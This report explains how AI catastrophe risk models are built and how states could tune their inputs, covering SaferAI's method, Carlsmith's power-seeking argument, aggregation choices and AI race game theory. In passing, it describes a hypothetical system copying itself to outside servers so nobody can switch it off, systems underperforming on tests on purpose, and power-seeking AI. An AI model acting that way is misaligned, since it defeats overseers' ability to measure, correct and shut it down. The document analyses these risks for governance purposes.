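# Which inputs to an AI catastrophe risk model states can tune, and how to check them

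## What the risk model contains and why its numbers matter to states

An AI catastrophe risk model estimates how likely artificial intelligence is to cause harm on a very large scale within some period. Its builders describe the ways the harm could come about, called scenarios, and split each one into steps. They assign a number to every step and combine the numbers into the probability of a specified harm, such as a 1% chance of an AI-caused disaster that kills more than a million people within ten years. Nuclear engineers and aviation regulators have long worked this way, but they have accident records and test data to draw on. There is no record of AI catastrophes, so much of any such model rests on judgement. Those judgements matter to states because governments have started to discuss common methods for assessing the risk, and a government may have to halt a project because of a model's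 result.

### From scenarios to a probability

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a detailed six-step method from SaferAI, a civil-society group that works on AI risk management. The paper applies the method to cyberattacks by criminals who use a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots.

The team first chooses the scenarios. In the cyber case, combining the types of attacker, target and attack method gives 560 possibilities, far too many to model, so the team keeps those that past incidents make plausible and adds a few novel ones. Second, it breaks each scenario into quantities that an expert can estimate: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage of an attack, and the damage from a successful attack. Third, it estimates those quantities for a world in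 which the attackers have no AI, mainly from historical rates and incident reports. This baseline lets the team isolate what AI adds.

Evidence about AI systems enters at the fourth step, where the team picks indicators of what a system can do. In practice these are benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). In the fifth step, experts turn benchmark results into probabilities. For example, they estimate how likely a criminal gang with access to a system would be to get through a given stage of the attack if a particular task were the hardest the system could reliably solve. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a degree of confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts then discuss their figures and may revise them. In the sixth step, a computer samples repeatedly from all these ranges (a Monte Carlo simulation) to produce a spread of possible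 results. From this spread, the team can calculate the chance that damage in a year exceeds a certain sum.

When every step of an attack has to succeed, the model multiplies the probabilities of the steps. When an attacker has several independent ways to do the same thing, the chance that at least one works is one minus the chance that all of them fail. In an invented example, ten gangs each make four attempts a year. They can get into a company's network by either of two independent routes, each with a 30% chance of working, so the chance of getting in is 1 − (0.7 × 0.7), or 51%. Once they are in, their malicious program works half the time, so 25.5% of the 40 attempts succeed. That makes 10.2 successful attacks a year, and at $2 million per attack, the expected annual damage is $20.4 million.

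Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they use expert judgement where data on harm traceable to AI are scarce, and that experts' estimates can reflect personal bias. To address this, they pool several experts and hold them to a fixed procedure. They also ran a small test that anyone reviewing another party's figures might want to copy. They gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, three of which they had falsified, along with the reasoning behind them. The expert objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one reviewer in a field with plenty of past attacks to compare against.

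The team has tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks such as ransomware, which are far from catastrophic. It believes the method will also work for biological weapons and for loss of control, meaning cases where people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, but it has not yet shown this. Loss of control has no baseline because the scenario does not exist without AI. The method also probably underestimates total risk where rare, enormous losses dominate, and Murray and colleagues advise modelling those separately. In every scenario, the estimates assume that tests reveal what an AI system can do. If testers fail to draw out its full ability, or the system underperforms on purpose, every figure based on the tests will be too low. The team expects that the probability of this happening would outweigh any other number in the model.

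### The six inputs

An input, also called a parameter, is a number or definition that goes into a risk model. A full model can have dozens. Six of them give states the most to argue about:

- Timelines (h): the chance that an AI system with the relevant capability exists within the period under assessment.
- The rival counterfactual (q): the chance that a rival builds a comparable system if this state holds back.
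- Safeguard efficacy (s): the share of dangerous failures that safeguards stop.
- The offence–defence term (d): the chance that a failure which gets past the safeguards becomes a catastrophe, given how attack compares with defence.
- The misalignment probability (p): the chance that a system pursues aims its developers did not intend, in a way that could do grave harm.
- Severity (L): the value placed on the harm if the catastrophe happens.

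A simple reference model combines four of these inputs to give the probability of catastrophe, R = h × p × (1 − s) × d. Anyone deciding how to act on R also needs q, to work out how much of the risk one state's restraint would remove, and L, to decide how much that reduction is worth.

Misalignment, which is easy to confuse with misuse, means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. A criminal who uses a system to break into a hospital's network is misusing it, because the system is doing what a person told it to do. A system would be misaligned if a company set it to cut the company's costs and it copied itself, unasked, to outside servers so that nobody could switch it off. Most misalignment is much less serious, such as a chatbot flattering its users, so p covers only the kind that could do grave harm.

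### What governments have agreed so far

On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about fifty political leaders, AI executives and researchers, in Paris and by video. The meeting produced the Paris Declaration, also known as the Paris Call, whose signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models (the most capable AI systems) and managing their risks. The framework would rest on common technical standards and methods, and would cover dangerous misuse and "model misalignment, including loss of control" (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include risk assessments. Henry Papadatos, who co-wrote SaferAI's six-step method, is among the civil-society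 signatories.

The Dutch copy names nine signatory states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Other copies name fewer. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports in *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* that leaders of those three took part in the meeting, and the declaration stayed open to new endorsements. They most likely signed a little later, though the Dutch list may simply record who attended. The Canadian copy also lacks the word "verification", which the French and Dutch copies include among the areas that need urgent results.

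Neither the United States nor China is on any of the lists. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion but the United States did not sign, and that the declaration contains no shared risk limits. BetaKit noted in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that it is also unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

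The United States and China are holding separate, narrower talks. At a summit in September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a China–US AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, according to The Straits Times in *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Before the two presidents next met, Bessent said both sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models. At their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Disputes over AI chips continue, and the two presidents were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes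 linger*.

None of this amounts to a shared risk assessment. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told reporters before the Shenzhen meeting that an arms-control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. On the incident channel, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether the agreement defines an "incident", and whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count. A risk model that uses the rate of past incidents as an input would produce different estimates depending on the definition.

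On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed something broader, a "Manchester Compact" on AI that would be the centrepiece of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails: human control over AI systems, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and confidence that AI serves the public good. Burnham relied on a letter from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. According to The Straits Times article *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute wrote that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

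The institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the Miami meeting. Leaders would then aim to agree the compact in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027, IBTimes UK reported in *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The compact is still a proposal, and none of the four guardrails includes a number. American support is doubtful. The Associated Press, in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), contrasted Burnham's position with a September post in which Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

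### What rides on the result

These talks all lack a risk threshold, the level of risk above which an activity may not go ahead. Other industries have them. The US aviation regulator requires that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, which Murray and colleagues convert to once in 114,155 aircraft-years. AI companies' safety frameworks mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, such as how much help it could give to someone building a weapon. They do not limit the resulting probability of harm. Murray and colleagues want risk models to make limits on that probability possible.

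Once a threshold exists, the inputs determine which AI systems exceed it. Suppose governments had agreed to tolerate $20 million a year in expected damage from the invented gangs described earlier. The AI system that helps them would be over the limit at $20.4 million. If the experts put the chance that the malicious program works at 48% instead of 50%, a figure no reviewer could show was wrong, expected damage would fall to about $19.6 million and the system would be allowed.

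The arithmetic is the same for catastrophe as for cybercrime, but the consequences are much larger. A state whose project is assessed as above the risk threshold might have to stop training a model, or slow down until its safeguards improve, while a competitor just below the threshold carries on. The assessment may also have financial consequences. In the Paris Declaration, policy makers recognise the need for legal frameworks that make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. If compensation or insurance ever depends on assessed risk, the model's inputs will help determine the amounts paid.

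### When a number is a strategic choice

A strategic choice means picking an input's value for the result it gives rather than because the evidence best supports it. A government can do this without making a false statement. For example, if the evidence allows anything between 10% and 40%, it can report 10% because that keeps its project under the threshold.

Honest disagreement can produce the same 10%, because two teams with nothing to gain may weigh the same evidence differently. SaferAI found a harmless example when human experts and language models prompted to act as experts produced different estimates of harm on the same risk model. The gap matched a difference in their reasoning. The language models' responses gave less weight to a benchmark made up entirely of hacking-competition puzzles, on the grounds that a system that had mastered it might not be much use to real attackers. Better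 evidence could resolve this kind of disagreement.

Wishful thinking is harder to classify. Officials who badly want a project to continue read the evidence generously and come to believe the 10% estimate. Their preference has shaped the number, as it would in a strategic choice, but they have no different private estimate.

If the consequences were reversed, so that a low figure would stop the project and a high one would save it, a team in honest disagreement would report the same number as before, a strategic team would switch immediately, and wishful thinkers would probably drift towards the new convenient figure without noticing. An examiner cannot run this experiment on a government, so they have to look for other evidence. The most useful is a gap between the figure that a state submits and the one in its own planning documents. Such a gap suggests a strategic choice, because wishful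 thinkers plan on the number they report. Without access to those documents, an examiner may not be able to tell strategy from wishful thinking.

SaferAI's precautions against bias do not solve this. Pooling several experts' estimates works when their errors partly cancel, but if one government picks all the experts, they may well err in the same direction.

How much room a state has to tune an input depends on whether the input is anchored or free. An input is anchored if measurements limit it to a narrow range, so that an examiner can show a distorted value to be wrong. The three falsified probabilities in SaferAI's test seem to have been anchored, at least for a reviewer who knew the field. An input is free if widely different values are all defensible on present evidence, or if it rests on a value judgement that no test result will settle, such as how much weight to give to people who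 would never be born if humanity died out.

Many inputs fall somewhere between the two, and a value that measurement constrained at one assessment may be open to dispute by the next. A benchmark stops distinguishing strong systems from weak ones when the best systems score close to the maximum, and Murray and colleagues exclude benchmarks that have reached that point. Red-teaming, in which experts try to provoke harmful behaviour from a system, gives richer evidence, but it applies to one model and soon goes out of date.

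## Finding which inputs move the answer

An examiner rarely has time to check every input in a risk model, so it makes sense to start with the inputs that have the most leverage. An input's leverage is how much the model's result changes when that input moves across its defensible range. A government gains nothing by tuning an input with no leverage, however much freedom it has to choose the value. When an input has high leverage, even an honest disagreement about its value can decide whether a project goes ahead.

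### The reference model, worked through

The reference model multiplies the inputs for timelines, misalignment, safeguards and the offence–defence balance:

R = h × p × (1 − s) × d

Each term takes the ones before it as given, and safeguards enter through the share of dangerous failures they miss (1 − s).

The formula is too crude for a government to rely on. It allows for only one system, although developers would probably build several. If each capable system had a 2% chance of ending in catastrophe and failures were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe from ten systems would be 18%. The formula also ignores deliberate misuse, since p covers only misalignment. It treats the inputs as independent, but in practice they tend to move together. A developer that reaches a dangerous capability early has had less time to align its systems and test its safeguards, so a high h probably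 comes with a high p and a low s. The formula also leaves out the rival counterfactual (q) and severity (L).

R is also the chance of a specified catastrophe, which differs from the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses the latter as the chance of the catastrophe times the chance that one of those endings comes with it or after it, plus the chance of reaching such an ending without the catastrophe, for instance through a slow loss of control. A party that swaps one outcome for the other can change the answer a great deal without changing h, p, s or d.

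The values below are invented to show the arithmetic, and the 1% in the middle is not an estimate of anything.

| Input | Low-risk value | Middle value | High-risk value | Risk if only this input moves | Share of the total spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines (h) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6% to 1.6% | 17% |
| Misalignment (p) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5% to 2% | 25% |
| Safeguards (s) | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.25% to 2.5% | 41% |
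| Offence–defence (d) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6% to 1.6% | 17% |
| All four together | 0.045% | 1% | 12.8% | 0.045% to 12.8% | 100% |

The highest result is about 284 times the lowest. Moving s across its range multiplies the risk by 10, moving p multiplies it by 4, and moving h or d multiplies it by about 2.7. These ratios multiply to give the total of about 284. Logarithms turn that multiplication into addition, so an input's share of the spread is the logarithm of its ratio divided by the logarithm of 284. For safeguards (s), using base 10, that is 1 divided by 2.45, or 41%.

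Safeguard efficacy has the most effect on the estimated risk, partly because the risk is proportional to the share of failures that safeguards miss. Raising the claimed efficacy from 90% to 95% halves the estimate, and raising it from 95% to 99% divides it by five. The same four-point increase from 50% to 54% would lower it by only 8%. Converting a claim about safeguards into a miss rate therefore makes it easier to judge how bold the claim is.

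The ranking also depends on the range chosen for each input. If tests varied s only between 0.7 and 0.9, its share would fall to 25% and misalignment would lead with 31%. A state that wants to keep attention off an input can therefore propose a narrow range for it. There is no authoritative ranking to check such a proposal against. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends this kind of analysis once models have enough data, but doesn't offer a ranking.

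### Why small changes pay

Because the model multiplies its inputs, modest changes to several of them can move the answer more than one large change. Suppose a government takes a fifth off every term in the middle case, so that h is 0.4, p is 0.16, s is 0.84 and d is 0.4. Each value is well within its range and would not look suspicious on its own, but the risk falls from 1% to 0.41%. To get the same result by changing only one input, the government would have to set h or d at about 0.2, or p at about 0.08, all outside the ranges in the table. Only the safeguards input, s, could produce that drop alone while staying within its range, at about 0.92.

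Longer models offer more room for this. Trimming 10% from each of twenty multiplied terms removes 88% of the result.

Checking inputs one at a time can miss those that change the answer only in combination. If the threshold were 0.5%, setting either the timeline or the offence–defence input to its lowest defensible value would leave the project's risk at 0.6%, still over the limit. An examiner might conclude that neither input mattered much. Setting both to their lowest values brings the risk down to 0.36%, which is under the limit.

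The direction of the departures is also worth checking. If a state's errors were independent and equally likely to fall on either side of the best evidence, all four would favour the state only one time in sixteen. Even so, four favourable errors are weak evidence of strategy, because an honest optimist about AI will tend to be optimistic at every step.

### Six premises and a dozen reviewers

A real model that many people filled in shows how widely such a product can vary. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written by an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, sets out the argument that misaligned AI could permanently disempower humanity by 2070. The argument has six premises, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy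 and persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, with a fairly accurate picture of what gaining power would do for them.

Carlsmith multiplied the six probabilities and got about 5%, which he raised to over 10% in May 2022. Using low and high values for the premises moved the original figure between roughly 1% and 40%. Even his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations were most salient to him.

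Twelve reviewers, including philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters, published their own numbers. Open Philanthropy also recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment for a review by "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Twenty-one superforecasters took part, and their figures date from May 2023.

| Premise, by 2070 | Original figure | Reviewers, lowest to highest | Superforecasters |
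|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 10% to over 99% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 20% to 90% | 90% |
| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 0.1% to 80% | 58% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 10% to 95% | 25% |
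| 5. This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity | 40% | under 1% to 95% | 5% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | under 0.1% to 98% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 0.00002% to over 77% | 1% |

These numbers date from 2021–2023 and are no guide to the risk today, but they show how a model behaves when different people use it. Two unusual responses affect the ranges. An anonymous reviewer who put premise 6 below 0.1% may have misread it, and the next lowest answer was 50%. The highest total came from *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its pessimism about AI. Soares merged several premises, so the ranges for premises 2 to 6 exclude those merged answers.

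The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest total. Among reviewers who answered all six questions, Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, gave the highest. Multiplying each man's answers together gives a result about two million times higher for Kokotajlo than for Thorstad. On the logarithmic scale used above, premise 3 accounts for 46% of that gap and premise 5 for another 36%. Timelines account for almost none of it, because Thorstad answered 75% and Kokotajlo 77%.

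Thorstad's answers were extreme, so we repeated the comparison using Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, who had the next lowest total of those who answered everything, about 0.4%. Kokotajlo's is 107 times as large. Premise 3 still accounts for the largest share of the gap, at 34%, and premise 5 is still second, at 25%. The share from timelines rises to 20%, so it depends on whose answers are compared.

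The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much less worried about the last three. Substituting their answer on premise 5 alone cuts the result by a factor of eight. Carlsmith found little in their written arguments to change the original view, and did not move far towards their estimates. Carlsmith was also unsure how much to defer to forecasters on such distant questions, where their track record offers less guidance.

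Premise 1 corresponds to h in the reference model, premise 3 is closest to p, and premise 5 covers much of d. No premise covers safeguards separately, but their effects are included in premises 3, 4 and 5. The reviews therefore support looking closely at misalignment and the path from failure to catastrophe, but they cannot show whether safeguards would affect the answer most, as they do in the invented example.

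Finding the inputs that most affect the answer may not bring people closer to agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had people concerned about AI risk and sceptics work through their disagreement, but neither side changed its views much, according to FRI's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The two groups' forecasts of existential catastrophe were about 20 percentage points apart, and FRI expected that learning the answer to one of the most important near-term questions would narrow that gap by only about one point.

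### Structure and pooling as hidden inputs

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on the field's technical foundations, describes both the structure of catastrophe scenarios and the values of the main inputs as contested. Choices about structure can change the result as much as a disputed probability can. They are also harder to see, and a table of values makes the dispute look as if it were only about the numbers.

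The simplest way to move the answer is to change the wording of a question. The superforecasters gave an 80% chance that the systems in premise 1 would be feasible by 2070. In the same project, they gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, would exist by then. A model could use either figure for "timelines", and choosing the looser definition would double the risk. Changing which harms count, and over what period, also matters. The forecasts of FRI's two groups were much closer together when the question covered a wider set of severe harms over the next thousand years, with medians of 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned.

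The method of combining several people's answers is another hidden input. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, using questions adapted from Carlsmith's model. The survey assumed that the AI gets built and separated out cases in which people set it to cause the catastrophe deliberately. The answers gave very different results depending on how Bates combined them:

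| Method of combining the answers | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Average people's direct answers to the overall question | 23.2% |
| Average the answers to each step, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then take the ordinary average | 17.3% |
| Mix different people's answers at random, multiply, then take the ordinary average | 9.6% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then take the geometric mean | 2.3% |
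| Mix different people's answers at random, multiply, then take the geometric mean | 1.6% |

Bates chose 1.6% as the headline figure but urged readers to look at the whole distribution. The figure comes from a computer simulation of 5,000 respondents, each built by picking the answer to each step at random from a different person. The answers are multiplied together, so one low answer makes the result small, and high answers can't offset it because no probability exceeds 100%. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% doesn't change that. About half the simulated respondents therefore came out below 3%, while around 5% came out at 50% or more.

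The geometric mean then pulls the summary towards the low end. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, so for 1% and 25% it is 5%, whereas the ordinary average is 13%. Bates applied it to odds, which makes little difference at low probabilities. The ordinary average is the better summary of such a distribution for deciding whether to permit a project, because a government that thinks a 1% risk and a 25% risk are equally likely faces a 13% risk overall.

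In two large comparisons, the geometric mean worked better than the ordinary average for merging different people's forecasts of the same event. But those forecasts were people's considered final views, while Bates applied the method to random mixtures of people's answers that nobody had put forward as a view.

Mixing experts' answers also distorts the result. If one expert gives 10% to each of four steps and another gives 90%, their totals are 0.01% and about 66%, which average 33%. If a computer shuffles their answers, the average drops to about 6%, because most of the shuffled sets contain some of the low answers. Real experts' answers do tend to be correlated. Among Carlsmith's reviewers, 13 of the 15 possible pairs of premises correlated positively, after a rough allocation of Soares's merged answers and the removal of one incomplete review. Bates warned that the method breaks down when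 inputs are correlated, but judged the correlations in the survey too weak to overturn the main finding. The drop from 17.3% to 9.6% suggests they were strong enough to matter to anyone near a threshold. Anyone pooling several states' submissions would need to settle the rule for combining them before seeing them.

The order of events can also change the answer. Carlsmith's model treats catastrophe as the result of a series of steps, each with its own probability, and ignores how long they take. Bates later rebuilt the model so that an AI catastrophe, an unrelated catastrophe and a solution to the alignment problem each take time to arrive, and whichever comes first decides the outcome. With the same survey data and each step's probability held at its average, the new structure lowered the risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe from 9.8% to 6.7%. Moving the invention of the AI from 2024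 to 2070 roughly halved the risk, because researchers had longer to solve the alignment problem.

Including time in the model is probably an improvement, but the rebuilt model generously assumes that alignment is a single discovery that removes the danger completely. Bates acknowledged that alignment may come in stages. A developer who wanted a lower figure could adopt the rebuilt model, cite a sound technical reason for it, and cut the estimated risk by about a third without changing any of the original probabilities.

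### Whether multiplying pushes the answer down

Soares objected to the method itself, because people who want to seem "reasonably uncertain" tend to put each step near 50%. Three steps at 50% multiply to 12.5% and six to about 1.6%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% falls between those two numbers, and Soares suspected that the format had produced it.

Part of the objection is that people seldom adjust their conditional probabilities enough. Someone who doubts the early steps has to estimate the later ones as if they had seen the early ones happen. If the early steps all came true, there was probably a common cause, such as governments being bad at managing new technology, and that cause makes the later steps more likely too. Multiplying the probabilities also leaves out catastrophes that happen even though one of the premises is false.

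Carlsmith had anticipated both points, and described the 5% as a lower bound that other routes might raise by a percentage point or two. A three-premise version of the argument, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, also came to about 5%, although Carlsmith admitted that long familiarity with the six premises may have shaped those numbers. In the exchange printed with Soares's comments, Carlsmith replied that some claims really do need many things to go wrong, and that refusing to break up a claim can hide how much it requires. For example, a prediction that somebody will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning during a shark attack should get a very low probability. A forecaster in the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI* added that good forecasters often break questions down this way, because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic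 events.

Soares's remedy was to write survival as a chain of conditions too. If humanity needs at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture, and the chances of these are 50%, 75% and 60%, then its chance of surviving is only 22.5%. Carlsmith answered that humanity might survive without meeting all three conditions, so the argument depends on how likely it is that each one is necessary. That seems right, and it applies equally to the premises of an argument for catastrophe.

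Cases in which the same people gave both a long product and a shorter or direct answer offer a rough measure of the bias:

- Bates's respondents averaged 23.2% when asked directly, against 18.7% from the product. For those who considered themselves experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%.
- Soares reached 77% with three premises and 69% with six.
- Kokotajlo's premises multiply to 44%, but his stated overall figure was 65%.
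- The superforecasters' six medians multiply to 0.2%, and their overall figure was 1%. Some of that gap arises because medians, unlike probabilities, need not multiply to the median of the totals.

The product is lower every time, which supports Soares on the direction of the effect. It is lower by between a tenth and a third, except among the superforecasters. A bias of that size could put a project under a threshold, but it cannot explain the gap between Soares's 77% and Carlsmith's 5%, which came from their disagreement about AI.

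A party can therefore tune the number of steps. A team that would put p at 20% if asked outright could split it into four conditions, give each a cautious-sounding 50%, and report about 6%. A party that wanted a high figure could instead split safety into four requirements and give each 70%, which leaves a 24% chance that all goes well. One defence is to ask the same experts for estimates using the long chain, a shorter chain and a single overall figure, and to make the party explain any large gap between them.

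## Working out which way each party would push

Once an examiner knows which inputs affect the result most, they can work out who would gain from changing them, and in which direction. Suppose a joint panel uses the reference model to decide whether a frontier AI project may continue. The frontrunner, the state furthest ahead in AI development, wants the panel to approve its project, and so does the company building the system. The laggard, the state behind it, wants the panel to hold the frontrunner back. A state with no frontier developer shares the danger but gets little of the profit, so it usually gains from restraint on all sides.

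The directions in this table follow from those interests alone. A party with a motive to push a figure may still report it honestly.

| Input | Frontrunner | Laggard, on the frontrunner's project | State with no frontier developer | Developer | What could reverse the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines (h) | Lower | Higher | Higher | Lower | The frontrunner or developer is asking for money, and an early date helps |
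| Rival counterfactual (q) | Higher | Lower | Lower | Higher | The laggard's own project comes up for review |
| Safeguards (s) | Higher | Lower | Lower | Higher | The state with no developer wants to buy or host the system |
| Offence–defence (d) | Lower | Higher | Higher | Lower | The frontrunner is asking for a larger defence budget |
| Misalignment (p) | Lower | Higher | Higher | Lower | The developer is describing a competitor's system |
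| Severity (L) | Lower | Higher | Higher | Lower | The frontrunner wants its rival to pause |

For most inputs, the direction follows from the formula, since a lower h, p or d and a higher s all reduce the estimated risk. For the rival counterfactual, q, the direction depends on whose project the panel is reviewing. If a rival would build the same system anyway, one state's restraint removes little risk, so a frontrunner gains from a high q when its own project is under review. The laggard wants a low q in that case, so it tries to convince the panel that it would hold back too. When the panel reviews the laggard's project, the laggard gains from arguing that the frontrunner will go ahead regardless. The laggard isn't necessarily being inconsistent if it submits a low q in the first case and a high q in the second, because the two figures describe different rivals.

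Some inputs are also more tempting to tune than others. The offence–defence balance and severity usually apply to every project under review, so a frontrunner that argues for lower values also makes its rival's project look safer. Safeguard efficacy, s, is specific to each project, so a party that inflates its own s gets the whole benefit. Because s also had the most leverage in the invented example, a party's claims about its own safeguards are a good place to start checking.

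The column for states with no frontier developer is the least reliable. Such a state may hope to buy access to the system, host its data centres or keep the frontrunner's military protection, which would give it reason to support the frontrunner's figures. A large developer can also have mixed motives, because high estimates of misalignment might lead to rules that are too expensive for smaller competitors to follow.

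### One government, several audiences

A government can want to give different audiences different values for the same input at the same time. A frontrunner would like to tell the panel that dangerous capabilities are a long way off, but tell the legislature that funds its AI programme that they are close. A developer has the same problem with regulators and investors.

It is harder to predict what a frontrunner would want its rivals to believe. Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that adversaries who see American AI development as a severe enough threat become more likely to take extreme preventive action, possibly including war. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the mere perception that a rival is months from a breakthrough can destabilise the international order, because states will act on rumours. A frontrunner worried about this would want to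 look further from a decisive capability than it is, or at least look harmless.

A state might also want to appear further ahead, in the hope that its rivals give up. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) uses a model to show when this could work. Two states race to develop a dangerous technology, and each divides its effort between performance and safety. The winner uses the technology, and the less it invested in safety, the greater the chance of a disaster that harms both states. The model compares races in which each state knows both states' capabilities, only its own, or neither.

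When both states' capabilities are public, a wide gap discourages cutting corners because the laggard has little hope of winning that way, while a narrow gap leads both states to cut corners to get ahead. The overall effect of making capabilities public depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. Compared with each state knowing only its own capability, public knowledge makes less decisive races safer, but it can make highly decisive races between hostile states more dangerous. A frontrunner that wants less corner-cutting therefore has reason to exaggerate a narrow lead and publicise a wide one, if its rivals will believe it.

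Rivals may not react as a laggard hopes when it exaggerates its capability. In October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the Soviet leadership hoped the United States would conclude that it was hopelessly behind and back down. The United States sped up instead. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, and by 1965 the American total had passed 1,000. The boast wasn't the only cause, since the US Air Force had privately come to believe by 1957 that the Soviets were far ahead. Still, the case shows that a laggard won't always play down its capability.

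Claims about military advantage can also support opposing arguments. Supporters of a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task, say that the first state to build it would dominate all the others. Katzke and Futerman (2024) reply in *The Manhattan Trap* that a system able to defeat a great power's military would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control of it. And rivals would have a reason to attack the project before it was finished. A government that stresses the military advantage to justify racing is therefore also making a case for a high L.

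### How a perceived cost can change a race

The game in Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, shows how much can depend on one such estimate. Two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause and maximise safety. Four variables determine which choice serves each state best:

- The capability gap is how far the frontrunner leads.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0, where losing the race costs nothing, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
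- The cost of lost control is a multiple of the value of winning safely. At a cost of 3, losing control is three times as bad as a safe win is good.
- Technological uncertainty is how unsure everyone is about what it takes to build the technology. The more there is, the less the result depends on capability.

Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, a figure based on expert surveys. Both states then suffer the full harm. A state that pauses may still win, and its system will be safe.

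If two equally capable states both pause, with the winner's advantage at 1 and uncertainty at 0.1, each has a 50% chance of a safe win and an expected payoff of 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to about 82%, and its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × cost). At a cost of 1 this is 0.57, so racing is better. At a cost of 3 it is 0.33, so pausing is better if the other state also pauses. If the other state races at the same cost, the expected payoff is −0.19 for pausing and −0.03 for racing, so a state that doesn't trust its rival to pause will race, even though both would prefer a mutual pause.

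The paper's formulas produce four possible outcomes. The second column below treats the two states as equal. The third gives the frontrunner a lead of 0.2, with which it wins 88% of the time if both states make the same choice.

| Outcome | Cost of lost control, equal states | Cost of lost control, frontrunner ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Both race ("preemption") | Below about 1.6 | Below about 1.35 |
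| Each pauses only if it trusts the other to ("trust") | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races ("subversion") | Does not occur | 1.35 to 3.6 |
| Both pause ("safe harmony") | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

Roussel and colleagues treat the cost as objective and the same for both states, and leave differing beliefs to future work. But they acknowledge that governments act on the cost they perceive. If each state acts on its own estimate, the thresholds in the table show what a state could gain by changing its rival's estimate.

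Suppose the frontrunner is 0.2 ahead and both states put the cost at 1. Both race, and the laggard has a 12% chance of winning. If the laggard persuades the frontrunner that the cost is 2, while still acting on its own estimate of 1, the frontrunner pauses. The laggard's chance of winning rises to 38%, and the chance of losing control falls from 15% to about 6% because the careless laggard still loses most of the time. The laggard therefore benefits from raising the frontrunner's estimate, even if the laggard cares about safety.

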